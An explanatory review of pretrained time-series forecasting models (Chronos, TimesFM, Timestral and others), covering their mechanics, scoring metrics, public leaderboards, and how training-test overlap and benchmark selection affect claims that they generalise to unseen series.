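# Do pretrained time-series models such as Chronos and TimesFM generalise to real-world series they have not met before?

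## What these models are and what counts as an unseen series

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as the hourly load on a power grid, a country's quarterly output or the number of people who open a web page each day. Forecasting means estimating future values from past ones. The past values used in a forecast are its context, and the number of future steps it covers is its horizon. Suppose a shop's quarterly sales, in thousands of pounds, were 20, 30, 40 and 30 in its first year and 22, 34, 42 and 34 in its second. A forecast of the third year's quarterly sales from these figures has a context of eight values and a horizon of four. Most people would expect sales to peak again in the third quarter, slightly higher than in the second year, but a forecasting method needs a rule to produce that estimate.

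For most of the history of forecasting, analysts fitted a separate statistical model to each series, so a model for this shop would be based only on its eight numbers. Over the past decade or so, researchers have also trained neural networks on whole datasets, such as the sales of every product in a supermarket chain, but they had to train again for each new dataset. A time-series foundation model does not need this retraining. Its developers train one network on a corpus, a very large collection of real and computer-generated series from many fields. Users then apply it to their own series without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. This is called zero-shot forecasting. For the shop, a user would enter the eight values and get a forecast of its third year. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, describe the change as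 a move from estimation on each dataset to pretraining across a corpus.

These models appeal to anyone with ten thousand series to forecast and no statistician. Whether such a user can trust the forecasts depends on how the models perform on series that were not used to build them. That is hard to find out because most published tests use old public datasets, and so do the training corpora.

### How Chronos and TimesFM turn a context into a forecast

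Chronos came out of Amazon in March 2024. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Chronos*, started from language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) out of a fixed vocabulary, and changed as little as they could to make such a model forecast numbers. Their main change was to turn the numbers into tokens. The software first divides every value by the average absolute value of the context,

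$$s=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}|x_i|,$$

where $C$ is the number of values in the context. For the shop $s$ is 31.5, and the last quarter's 34 becomes 1.08. The software then sorts the scaled values into 4,094 equally spaced bins, with centres from −15 to +15. The value 1.08 lands in the 2,195th bin, and that bin is its token.

The network uses the sequence of tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until it reaches the end of the horizon. Multiplying the centre of each token's bin by $s$ turns the tokens back into pounds. One run yields one possible third year for the shop. Ansari and colleagues drew 20 such paths for each series in their tests and measured the spread of the forecast from them.

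Chronos's training penalty depends only on the probability that the network gave to the correct bin, so probability placed on the neighbouring bin earns no more credit than probability placed at the far end of the scale. The network has to learn the order of the bins from the data. Ansari and colleagues found that it does, with its probabilities gathering on neighbouring bins, sometimes in two separate clusters where the data suggest two likely outcomes. The bins also cap every forecast at 15 times the average size of the values in the context, a limit of 472.5 for the shop. The spacing between bins is a harmless 0.23 for the shop, but it is about 73 for a series that hovers around 10,000, and smaller movements disappear. Chronos also takes no calendar information, so quarterly and hourly series enter in the same form and the model has to infer any seasonality from the values.

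Google's TimesFM appeared a few months earlier and processes a series in longer pieces. The model, described in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023), cuts the context into patches of 32 consecutive values. A small network turns each patch into a vector, and a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, uses the vectors of all the patches so far to forecast the next 128 values. With 256 past values and a horizon of 256, the first pass produces steps 257 to 384. The software appends these to the context as if they were observed, and a second pass produces steps 385 to 512. With output patches of 32 values, the same forecast would have taken eight passes, and each pass after the first would have relied on earlier forecasts. When Das and colleagues varied the output length from 8 to 128 on a task with a horizon of 512,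 the error fell at every increase. The shop's eight values fill a quarter of a patch, so the software pads the rest with zeros and marks them for the network to ignore. This first version of TimesFM returned a single number for each future step and no measure of uncertainty.

The training corpora also differ. Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos on about 890,000 series from 28 public datasets, which they blended into new combinations, and on artificial series, which made up a tenth of the training samples. Das and colleagues built the TimesFM corpus mainly from Wikipedia page views. Hourly views from January 2012 to November 2023, together with their daily, weekly and monthly totals, account for more than nine-tenths of its time points. The rest came from Google search trends, several public datasets and three million artificial series, though the artificial series supplied a fifth of the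 training samples.

Later versions have grown more alike. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) drops bins and random draws in favour of patches, and raises the longest context from 512 values to 8,192. The model directly outputs 21 quantiles for each future step. A quantile is a value below which the outcome should fall with a stated probability, so sales should fall below the 90th percentile nine times in ten. Group attention lets the forecast of one series draw on others in the same group, such as related products or a weather series. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), announced on 31 August 2026, also accepts several series at once, along with inputs whose future values the user already knows, such as planned promotions. It has 330 million parameters, up from 200 million in the first version, and a corpus of more than a trillion time points. It forecasts the whole horizon in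 one pass and returns nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Results for "Chronos" or "TimesFM" can therefore concern quite different models, depending on the version.

### The methods they have to beat

The simplest baseline is seasonal naive, which a method must beat to be worth running. It repeats the value from one season earlier, or the last value if the series has no season. For the shop's third year, it forecasts 22, 34, 42 and 34.

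Three classical methods are stronger baselines. ARIMA forecasts from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors, often after replacing the series with its step-to-step changes to remove a trend. Exponential smoothing, or ETS, keeps running estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern and updates them with each new value, so the influence of old values decays exponentially. Theta, in its standard form, removes the seasonal pattern and averages a straight trend line with an exponentially smoothed forecast. It won the M3 forecasting competition in 2000.

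Studies nearly always run automatic versions of the classical methods, in which software tries many variants on each series and keeps the one with the best balance of fit and simplicity. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, point out that the analyst tells the classical methods how long the season is (12 steps for monthly data), while TimesFM-3 receives only the raw numbers. They regard this as ordinary practice, since people usually know that their data are monthly. But the classical methods can learn only from the series they are forecasting, which is a disadvantage when that series is short.

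### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a foundation model forecasts the shop's third year. The first row below shows the actual figures for that year, in thousands of pounds.

| Third year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 26 | 39 | 48 | 37 |
| Seasonal naive forecast | 22 | 34 | 42 | 34 |
| Model, median | 24 | 36 | 44 | 40 |
| Model, 10th percentile | 20 | 31 | 38 | 33 |
| Model, 90th percentile | 28 | 41 | 47 | 47 |

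The median serves as the model's point forecast. It misses by 2, 3, 4 and 3, a mean absolute error of 3. Such an error would be poor for a kiosk and superb for a supermarket chain, so the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, divides it by a yardstick from the series itself, the average error of seasonal naive within the context:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{e}{d},\qquad e=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=C+1}^{C+H}|y_t-f_t|,\qquad d=\frac{1}{C-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{C}|y_t-y_{t-m}|.$$

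Here $e$ is the forecast's average error, $d$ is the yardstick it is divided by, $y_t$ is the actual value at step $t$, $f_t$ is the forecast of that value, $C$ is the context length, $H$ is the horizon, and $m$ is the season length (4 for the shop, 1 for a series without a season). The quarters of the shop's second year differed from those of its first by 2, 4, 2 and 4, so $d$ is their average, 3. The model's average error $e$ is also 3, so its MASE is 1.0. A lower MASE is better. Seasonal naive's forecasts for the third year are off by 4.5 on average, which gives a MASE of 1.5. This is above 1 because sales grew faster in the third year than in the second.

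A short context makes the denominator less reliable. When Ebrahim and colleagues simulated a monthly seasonal process many times, the denominator varied between series by about a third of its average with 24 months of context and by about a tenth with 200 months.

MASE judges one number per step and ignores the model's uncertainty. Quantile loss scores the percentiles as well. For a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$ and an outcome $y$, it is

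$$\tau\,(y-q)\ \text{ if } y>q,\qquad (1-\tau)\,(q-y)\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

At the 90th percentile, an outcome above the forecast adds nine times as much loss per unit as one below it. In the third quarter the shop sold 48 against a 90th percentile of 47, a loss of 0.9. In the fourth it sold 37 against 47, and although the gap was ten times as wide, the loss was only 1.0. The average loss over the four quarters and the three percentiles in the table is 0.93. Dividing by the same yardstick of 3 gives a scaled quantile loss of 0.31. The weighted version in the Chronos papers instead doubles the loss and divides it by the size of the outcomes, which gives 0.05 here and lets large series dominate a dataset's total. Quantile loss, doubled and averaged over many levels, approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a measure of the whole forecast distribution, and many papers use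 the two names interchangeably.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast interval. The interval between the 10th and 90th percentiles should contain 80% of outcomes. It contains the outcomes for three of the shop's four quarters, or 75%, but four outcomes are far too few to tell whether the shortfall is due to chance. A forecast can also have high coverage simply because its intervals are wide. An interval from 0 to 100 in every quarter would have contained all four outcomes but been useless to the shopkeeper. Quantile loss penalises this excess width, so the average loss rises from 0.93 to 3.83 with that interval.

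Scores are hard to compare across studies because studies scale errors differently. Some leaderboards divide a model's MASE by the MASE of seasonal naive on the same test period, which gives the shop forecast a score of 1.0 divided by 1.5, or 0.67. Others turn this ratio into a skill score, the percentage improvement over seasonal naive, here 33%. Das and colleagues divided TimesFM's error on one group of datasets by that of a forecast that repeats the last value, even for seasonal series. Repeating 34 all year would have missed by 7.5 on average, so the shop forecast scores 0.40 on their scale. A MASE above 1 does not necessarily mean that a model did worse than seasonal naive on the test period. In the Chronos results for hourly electricity use, the largest model has a MASE of 1.44 and seasonal naive has 1.84, a ratio of 0.78.

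To summarise results over many datasets, the Chronos and TimesFM papers both take the geometric mean of the ratios of the model's error to the baseline's. If a model has half the baseline's error on one dataset and double on another, the geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, so the model matches the baseline overall. The arithmetic mean would be 1.25, which would make the model look worse than the baseline.

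### Four senses of "unseen"

Papers in this field often call their test data unseen, but they mean different things by it. In the strictest sense, the values were recorded after the model's training ended, so the model cannot have memorised them. A test on such values is called a temporal hold-out, though earlier values from the same series may still have been in the training corpus. Withholding values that already existed during training is a weaker precaution. Ansari and colleagues did this for 15 of their datasets, training Chronos on all but the final stretch of each series and testing it on that stretch. They rightly labelled these results "in-domain" and kept them apart from the zero-shot ones.

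More often the word means that the series was absent from the corpus. *$t_0$* (2026), a report on a rival foundation model, uses it this way, as do the Chronos papers, which include this condition in their definition of zero-shot. The two ideas are better kept separate, because zero-shot describes how someone uses a model, and a model can make a zero-shot forecast of a series it has memorised. Leakage is direct when the test series itself was in the corpus, and indirect when the test series was absent but the corpus contained closely related series covering the same dates.

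The zero-shot tests of the first Chronos model raise the question of indirect leakage. They included daily Covid deaths from January to August 2020, and the training corpus included daily views of 100,000 Wikipedia articles from 2007 to 2022, when many readers were looking up the pandemic. Ansari and colleagues accept in a footnote that, strictly, test data should begin after the last observation in the corpus, but they judge the risk to be minimal because the datasets share no more than broad categories. The design of Chronos supports their view, because the model takes no dates as input and so could not match the two series by date. It would have to recognise the shape of a curve.

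Some datasets in GIFT-Eval, a public leaderboard, are only partly unseen for Chronos-2. Its training corpus contains earlier portions of them, but none of the portions used for testing. For strictly zero-shot results, its developers point to a variant they trained only on artificial series.

In a third sense, a series is unseen only if the corpus contained nothing of the same kind. Chronos trained on monthly, weekly, daily and hourly series from the M4 forecasting competition, and its zero-shot tests included the quarterly and yearly series from that competition. The corpus did not contain those test series, but it contained many similar ones. This overlap is legitimate, since pretraining is meant to carry patterns over from similar series. However, a good score on such series is weak evidence that the model will do well in a field the corpus did not cover.

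Artificial test series can still resemble a model's training data. Ebrahim and colleagues generated their own series so that no model could have seen them, but they state that a model may still be familiar with the family the series belong to. The artificial part of the first TimesFM corpus was generated from autoregressive processes, sine waves, trends and sudden steps, which a researcher would also naturally use to generate test series. Ebrahim and colleagues add that nobody can assume which way such familiarity biases their comparison, since TimesFM-3's artificial training data resemble both the processes that suit classical methods and those that do not.

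The last sense concerns benchmark selection, in which developers choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores. The benchmark then influences the final model even if none of its series entered the corpus. Das and colleagues compared input patches of 8 to 128 values on the Monash archive, a collection of public datasets. Lengths of 16 and 32 did best, and they chose 32, which trains almost twice as fast. They also report TimesFM's leading zero-shot result on this archive. Ansari and colleagues likewise measured the effect of model size, context length and the share of artificial data on their zero-shot benchmark. The most consistent gains came at around 10% artificial data, the share in their main models.

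Picking the best-scoring version of a model inflates its reported score by an amount that depends on the number of versions and the noise in the benchmark. Suppose ten versions are equally accurate and their scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The best score will overstate that version's accuracy by about 1.5 points on average. Real versions are tested on the same data, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. A few coarse choices, such as patch length, cannot fit a model very closely to a benchmark, so years of development against the same public leaderboard are a greater worry.

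A single number can be unseen in one of these senses but not in another. One example is the number of views that a long-established Wikipedia article receives on one day in October 2026, used as a test for TimesFM-3. The model card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, lists page views up to November 2023 among the training data, so the model was not trained on this count. Google released the model at the end of August, so the developers could not have used the count to choose between versions either. But the article's earlier history was very probably in the training data, because Das and colleagues downloaded the views of every Wikimedia page for the first TimesFM and removed only the series with too many zeros. A count from June 2026 would also be absent from the training data, but the developers could have used such data to choose between versions. An article created in October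 2026 has no earlier history that the model could have been trained on, but the first TimesFM corpus contained millions of series of the same kind. Accurate forecasts of the new article's daily views would be real evidence that the model can forecast new dates and new articles, but very little evidence that it can forecast readings from a sensor unlike anything in its training data.

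## Public leaderboards: GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME

Developers at first tested zero-shot forecasting on collections they chose themselves, such as the in-domain and zero-shot datasets for Chronos and the Monash archive for TimesFM. Both tests were narrow by later standards, because the Chronos horizons ran only from 6 to 56 steps and the Monash scores covered only point forecasts, not uncertainty. Each team also chose its own split between training and test data, so one team's test set could be part of another's training data, which made it hard to compare models fairly.

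Shared leaderboards compare models on the same tasks. Developers run their models on published data and submit the scores. The leaderboards they now cite most often are GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME.

### GIFT-Eval

*GIFT-EVAL* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), from Salesforce, brings together 23 datasets containing about 144,000 series from economics and finance, energy, healthcare, nature, sales, transport, and web and cloud services. The intervals between values range from ten seconds to a year. Each combination of dataset, frequency and horizon is a separate task, making 97 in total. Short horizons run from 6 to 60 steps. Many datasets also have a medium horizon ten times as long and a long one fifteen times as long, so a dataset with a 48-step short horizon is also forecast at 480 and 720 steps.

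The model is tested on the last tenth of each dataset, which it forecasts in consecutive windows, each as long as the horizon. Aksu and colleagues allowed training on the first nine-tenths and released a separate pretraining collection of 88 datasets that does not overlap with the test data. The leaderboard divides a model's error on each task by the error of the seasonal naive forecast and takes the geometric mean of the 97 ratios, once for MASE and once for CRPS. Every task has equal weight, however many series it contains. Economic and financial series make up 69% of the series but only 6 of the 55 pairs of dataset and frequency, so a high rank is weak evidence about a model's skill on economic data.

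The *GIFT-Eval* leaderboard's "zero-shot" label depends on what a model trained on as well as how people use it. Under a rule of 25 August 2025 in the leaderboard's notes, a model gets the label only if it trained on neither the test data nor the open nine-tenths. Models that trained on the open part count as "pretrained". Chronos-2 led the pretrained category in April 2026, according to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026).

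The two entries for TiRex-2 give a rough idea of how much this exposure improves scores. The company NXAI entered the model in both categories, with the same architecture but different training data. The pretrained entry has a MASE ratio of 0.678 and the zero-shot entry 0.697. This difference of about 3% is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring models near the top.

### fev-bench

The second benchmark, *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), comes from Amazon, the company behind Chronos. It has 100 tasks from 96 datasets. About two-thirds of the datasets cover energy, retail and cloud computing. Most datasets appear only once, with a forecast horizon that suits their use, such as 168 hours for energy demand or 30 days for shop sales. Shchur and colleagues argue that repeating a dataset at several horizons, as GIFT-Eval does, adds correlated tasks and little new information.

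The main novelty of fev-bench is that 46 of its tasks come with covariates, which are additional inputs, such as prices, holidays or temperature, that the model may use but does not have to forecast. The headline figure is a skill score based on a geometric mean over tasks, calculated separately for MASE and scaled quantile loss.

To correct for leakage, fev-bench requires developers to declare every task whose dataset was in their model's training corpus at the same frequency, even if only in part. It then replaces the model's scores on those tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older Amazon model that had trained on none of the data. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) reports that this affects eight tasks for t0-alpha, a model from a start-up called The Forecasting Company, and lowers its skill score from 42.9% to 42.2%. Training on the same data at another frequency does not count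 as leakage, so a model may train on a dataset's hourly values and then forecast its daily totals.

fev-bench also compares pretrained models with a strong classical baseline, an ensemble of statistical methods. Shchur and colleagues report a MASE skill score of 16.4% for the ensemble and 35.5% for Chronos-2, which means that Chronos-2's error was 23% lower. Part of that advantage comes from covariates, which the ensemble did not use. Chronos-Bolt does not use them either and scores 26.5%, an error 12% below the ensemble's. The ensemble failed on four tasks, which the benchmark scored as seasonal naive, but four tasks in a hundred are unlikely to account for a gap of this size. On public data, then, pretrained models are more accurate on average than a serious classical competitor.

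### TIME's criticisms and its new data

In *It's TIME*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) criticise how earlier benchmarks were built, including GIFT-Eval, which co-author Chenghao Liu had also worked on. They argue that new benchmarks mostly reuse old datasets, which have had years to enter training corpora. They also found unchecked series with extreme outliers or long gaps. Many tasks bore little relation to practical forecasting, because the designers applied a fixed horizon, such as 720 steps, to every dataset or scaled it mechanically with the frequency. They also argue that averages by field or frequency do not explain why a model does well.

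They also show that a forecast can score well and still be useless. On one test window, TimesFM-2.5, the predecessor of TimesFM-3, had a MASE of 0.662, well below 1, but its forecast missed the sharp spikes that made up the series' pattern.

TIME has 98 tasks from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. The data came from government portals, industrial and academic partners, open repositories and forecasting competitions. Software first repaired the timestamps and flagged series that were nearly constant, had too many gaps or were statistically indistinguishable from random noise. It also replaced any value more than nine interquartile ranges from the local median with the preceding value. People then decided which series to keep, because the same pattern can be a flaw in one dataset and a real feature of another. They regarded near-identical occupancy figures for different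 car parks as redundant, but kept economic indicators that move together because economies behave that way. They chose forecast horizons to suit each application, with help from a language model.

This cleaning improves the benchmark but also makes it easier than everyday forecasting. A company still has to forecast a product whose sales look like noise, and the filter for nearly constant series could flag a spare part that sells on a few days a month.

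The new datasets, though described as "fresh", may also not be unseen. The data date from 2020 to 2025, as Meyer and colleagues note, so they existed before the 2026 models were trained. They are unseen only if developers left them out of the training corpus, and even then the corpus could contain related series from the same years. Shchur and colleagues point out that nothing prevents future models from training on TIME, so it too depends on what developers disclose about their training data.

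### Standings in autumn 2026

When TimesFM-3 was released, Jain and Sen said it was well ahead of other models on the major benchmarks. In tables dated 22 September, Meyer and colleagues also ranked it first among the zero-shot models they compared on all three benchmarks. Their own new model, t0-beta, came third on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench and fifth on TIME. By mid-October a successor, t0-gamma, had overtaken TimesFM-3 on every measure.

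The latest standings found date from 15 October, when the French company Mistral released a family of models called Timestral. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) ranks the largest version, with 209 million parameters, first among pretrained and zero-shot models on all three leaderboards. The technical report, *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026), gives scores for more than thirty models. The table below shows the largest version of each model with results on all three leaderboards. Every figure is a MASE-based error relative to the seasonal naive forecast, so lower is better. The fev-bench figures are 100% minus the published skill score.

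| Model | Developer | GIFT-Eval | TIME | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | Mistral | 0.6575 | 0.6262 | 0.6051 |
| t0-gamma | The Forecasting Company | 0.6608 | 0.6370 | 0.6201 |
| TimesFM-3 | Google | 0.6668 | 0.6398 | 0.6218 |
| t0-beta | The Forecasting Company | 0.6865 | 0.6647 | 0.6514 |
| Toto-2.0-2.5B | Datadog | 0.6956 | 0.6419 | 0.6746 |
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 0.6978 | 0.6620 | 0.6450 |
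| TimesFM-2.5 | Google | 0.7050 | 0.6686 | 0.6980 |
| TiRex | NXAI | 0.7158 | 0.6831 | 0.6999 |
| Moirai-2.0 | Salesforce | 0.7281 | 0.7030 | 0.7278 |
| Toto-1.0 | Datadog | 0.7501 | 0.6980 | 0.7177 |
| Sundial | Tsinghua University | 0.7502 | 0.7576 | 0.7525 |

The order hardly changes across the three leaderboards. Timestral, t0-gamma and TimesFM-3 always take the first three places, and TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and Sundial also keep theirs. The only changes are among t0-beta, Toto-2.0 and Chronos-2, which take fourth to sixth place in varying order, and between Moirai-2.0 and Toto-1.0. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench should agree to some extent, because some of fev-bench's datasets come from GIFT-Eval. TIME is a better check because its data are new. If memorised test series had determined the ranking on GIFT-Eval, the ranking should have changed much more on TIME.

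The size of the advantage over seasonal naive is harder to compare across leaderboards. Ten of the eleven models do better on TIME than on GIFT-Eval by MASE, but all eleven do worse by CRPS, with TimesFM-3 going from 0.456 to 0.536. Memorisation should push both measures the same way, so the difference probably depends more on how well seasonal naive suits each collection.

Covariates explain part of the change in rankings in the middle of the table. The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) compares t0-beta with the largest Toto-2.0 model on each fev-bench task. t0-beta had the lower quantile loss on 29 of the 42 tasks with time-varying covariates but on only 17 of the other 58. The overall fev-bench ranking of these two models is therefore a poor guide for users without covariates.

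The choice of metric can matter more than the choice of leaderboard. The Timestral report gives scores for Falcon-2.0 only on GIFT-Eval. The model ranks fourth there by MASE because its central forecasts are among the best, but twenty-first by CRPS because its quantiles are mediocre.

Many of the gaps are also too small to trust. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026), a paper on a model called PatchTST-FM, tested how far such gaps depend on the benchmark's particular tasks. It redrew the tasks at random many times and recomputed the ratio between two models' scores each time. On GIFT-Eval, PatchTST-FM's MASE was 1.3% higher than that of Chronos-2, with a 95% interval from 1.3% lower to 4.1% higher. On the same benchmark, Timestral leads t0-gamma by 0.5% and TimesFM-3 by 1.4%. The interval's width varies between pairs of models, but leads of this size on one leaderboard could easily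 be due to chance, so coming first on three leaderboards is better evidence.

Claims to be "first on GIFT-Eval" often refer to different lists. *TW3Cast* (2026) counted 129 complete entries on the leaderboard on 14 September, including ensembles, fine-tuned models and automated systems that choose between other people's models. Mistral compared Timestral with 83 pretrained and zero-shot entries. *RacineCast-1*, a weighted average of four public models' forecasts, claimed to be first on the whole leaderboard in July. IBM Research said its model FlowState-r1.1 ranked first for point forecasts among zero-shot, replicable models without leakage. FlowState-r1.1's ratio of 0.7015 is slightly worse than the 0.6978 of Chronos-2, which does not qualify for the zero-shot category.

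### Hyndman's advice on reading the claims

In August, Rob Hyndman, a statistician and co-author of a standard forecasting textbook, published his answers to a journalist's questions about these models. He accepts that the models make forecasting easier for organisations without statisticians, but says there is "not yet a demonstrated shift in how accurate forecasts are in general" (Hyndman, 2026, *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*).

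Hyndman first tests a claim by asking whether the classical baseline was good. He cites a critique by Christoph Bergmeir, who found that papers often tune the classical methods badly, leave out the ensembles that made them strong, or omit them entirely. The leaderboards' headline scores fail this test because they are measured against seasonal naive, which is easy to beat. The statistical ensemble on fev-bench is much closer to a good baseline, and the pretrained models beat it. That result is some evidence against Hyndman's general verdict, though it comes from a company that develops such models and is based on public data.

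His second concern is public data. He cites an audit of 22 models and 401 datasets, in which only 6% of the datasets were absent from every model's training data, and adds that a shared shock such as Covid can cause indirect leakage. He advises organisations to ignore leaderboards and run a rolling test on their own data. In a rolling test, they forecast from a series of past dates, using only what was known on each date, and compare the forecasts with what happened.

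He also warns that an average over many fields can hide poor results on the one kind of series a business needs to forecast. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) supports this by sorting series into eight groups by structure. On the 20-task version of fev-bench, the relative error of TimesFM-3 ranges across these groups from about 0.25 to 0.79. The best model can also depend on the series. t0-beta and Chronos-2 are less than one point apart in overall skill on fev-bench, but t0-beta won 43 of the 100 tasks and Chronos-2 won most of the rest.

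Hyndman's last point is about practical burdens, including computing, delays, dependence on a supplier and the difficulty of explaining a forecast. He describes classical methods and simple combinations of them as cheap and fast. The evidence on speed is less favourable to them than he suggests. In the fev-bench tests, Chronos-2 needed a median of 0.8 seconds per 100 series on a graphics processor, while the statistical ensemble, which fits several models to each series, needed 147 seconds. A single classical method would be quicker than the ensemble, and it would still be much easier to explain.

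### Benchmark selection

Keeping test data out of the training corpus does not prevent benchmark selection, because developers can still compare versions of a model by their scores. Developers certainly consider the benchmarks while building their models. Google Research trained TimesFM-3 on the GIFT-Eval pretraining collection but removed the datasets that overlap with fev-bench. Meyer and colleagues likewise built the corpora for t0-beta around the list of fev-bench datasets. Both teams followed the rules, which required them to plan for the benchmark before training. NXAI went further and entered a different version of TiRex-2, trained on different data, for each of GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. That can keep each test set out of the corpus, but users cannot download one model that earned both scores.

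Shchur and colleagues offer the 20-task version of fev-bench for model development, and state that they put suitability for development ahead of a test fully free of leakage. They considered hiding the test data, as some competitions do, or collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. They decided against both because researchers could not see where their models fail if the data were hidden, and would have to wait months for future outcomes. Those are good reasons for a development tool, but leaving the test data public makes fev-bench a poor final test of how models handle series they have not met before.

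Developers disclose little about how they choose between versions of a model. Petralia and colleagues do not say how they chose the released Timestral models or whether benchmark scores played a part. They also name none of the real datasets in the mixture used for the second stage of training, so outsiders cannot check for overlap with the benchmarks. Meyer and colleagues disclose more. They name the real corpus behind t0-alpha and released the model as it stood at step 150,000, where the training schedule ended, which suggests that they did not pick the best-scoring checkpoint. But they do not explain how they chose the proportions of real and artificial data. They also used series from GIFT-Eval to compare several ways of extending very long forecasts. The released model uses the most accurate one, but they do not say whether they chose it before or after the comparison.

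Teams can compare versions of a model without using the test scores, because GIFT-Eval reserves the last window before each test period for validation. *TW3Cast*, a system that selects among fine-tuned models, made all its choices on the training portion. *RacineCast-1* fixed the weights of its average in a public record before running the test. Both systems still depend on other teams' models, so they inherit any selection based on benchmark scores that went into those models.

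The best of 83 scores is likely to include some luck, even if no team tuned its model to the benchmark. A benchmark too new to have guided development gives some idea of how much. IND-Eval, a set of 187 tasks from energy, manufacturing and transport, appeared in October 2026, the same month as Timestral. Petralia and colleagues ran their models and eleven competitors on it. Timestral led t0-gamma by about 7%, compared with 0.5% on GIFT-Eval. If the GIFT-Eval lead had come only from selection or luck, it should have shrunk on new tasks. However, Mistral ran this comparison itself and markets Timestral to industrial customers, so these tasks may resemble what its developers had in mind when they designed the artificial training data.

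## Overlap between training data and test data: an audit and a rain-gauge experiment

A low error on GIFT-Eval or fev-bench is evidence of generalisation only if the model did not achieve it by training on the test series. The leaderboards largely rely on developers to declare any overlap between training and test data. Other researchers have examined how often overlap occurs, and a few have tried to measure how much it lowers a model's error. This effect is harder to measure than the overlap itself, because training on a series does not always improve a model's forecasts of it.

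### An audit of 401 datasets

The audit that Hyndman cites came from Paderborn University. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025, since updated), Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues traced how the developers of 22 models published by January 2026 had used each of 401 datasets. Some developers trained on a dataset, some trained on its earlier part and tested on the rest, and some kept it for zero-shot tests. All 22 models could be compared on equal terms only on the 6% of datasets, about two dozen, that none of them had trained on.

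A typical model has not necessarily trained on 94% of public data, because a dataset is excluded as soon as one team trains on it, and teams differ widely in what they use. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked the documentation of six models against 137 datasets from GIFT-Eval and its pretraining collection. They found that TimesFM-2.0 had trained on 12 of the datasets, Chronos on 19 and the first Moirai model on 132, so a dataset that is useless for testing Moirai may still be a good test for TimesFM.

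Pretrained time-series models are hard to compare because some were trained on data used to test others. Lag-Llama and Timer, for example, were pretrained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand. Moirai was trained on part of it and tested on the rest, while Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it zero-shot.

Overlap is also hard to spot, because repositories rename, rescale and resample the same data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues found that the Elecdemand dataset is part of the Australian one with every value divided by 1,000. Conversely, two ride-share datasets with the same name, year and cited source contain different trips, one Uber's and the other Lyft's. Chronos was trained on solar power data from every US state at five-minute and hourly intervals, while GIFT-Eval tests models on solar data from Alabama alone, at intervals from ten minutes to a week. The TiRex and Toto teams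 noticed this connection and left the solar data out of their training as a precaution.

In their audit, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues also found a possible case of direct leakage in the first TimesFM paper. An hourly traffic dataset appears both in the pretraining corpus and in the Monash results that Das and colleagues reported as zero-shot. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues call this a potential overlap because they worked from the paper's own description. One dataset can only slightly change an average over the whole archive, but neither the developers nor the reviewers seem to have noticed the possible overlap.

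Independent testers make the same mistake. FoundTS, a 2024 benchmark by Zhe Li and colleagues, included three datasets that some of the tested foundation models had trained on. The Paderborn researchers calculated that those models beat the best competitors by 47% to 184% on the three datasets and by 0.3% to 14% elsewhere. These figures presumably express how much higher the competitors' errors were, since one error cannot be 184% lower than another. The three datasets may also have suited the models for reasons other than the overlap.

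### Looking for traces in the model

If documentation is unreliable, an auditor might try to tell from the model itself whether it has trained on a dataset. A low error is poor evidence, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast even for a model that has not trained on it. Li and colleagues instead fine-tune the model briefly on the suspect dataset. They expect a model that has already trained on the data to improve quickly while its weights barely change. They divide the relative drop in error by the distance the weights have moved, and compare the result with those of four reference forecasters that never trained on time series, including one pretrained on photographs. This comparison is meant to separate datasets the model has trained on from those that are merely easy to forecast.

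The method works better than using the error alone, but still not well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its best version scores 0.125, against 0.044 for the raw error. Some of the weakness may come from the labels, which are based on the same incomplete documentation. Li and colleagues also set a strict threshold to avoid false accusations.

They then ran the detector on 50 datasets from the TIME benchmark. It flagged only 8 of the 300 pairs of model and dataset, which they take as support for the claim that TIME is fresh. This is weak support, because the detector would probably have cleared most of TIME even if the datasets had leaked. Its average success rate over leaked and clean datasets is 60%, so if it correctly clears 97% of the clean ones, it catches only about a quarter of the leaked ones. Shchur and colleagues regard automatic detection as an open problem, so fev-bench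 relies on declarations.

### Correlated series from the same dates

Even a perfect search for copies would miss indirect leakage. For example, a model trained on German share prices through the crash of early 2020 has learned something about American prices in the same weeks.

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues cite a demonstration by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) with passenger numbers in Madrid. Rodrigo and Ortiz trained one model on bus, road and train traffic up to the start of the test period, and a second on the same series up to the end of the test period. Both models then forecast metro traffic, which neither had seen. The second model's average error was 248, which was 43% lower than the first model's 439. Almost every training series moved closely with the metro, so the result shows how large the effect can be in favourable conditions.

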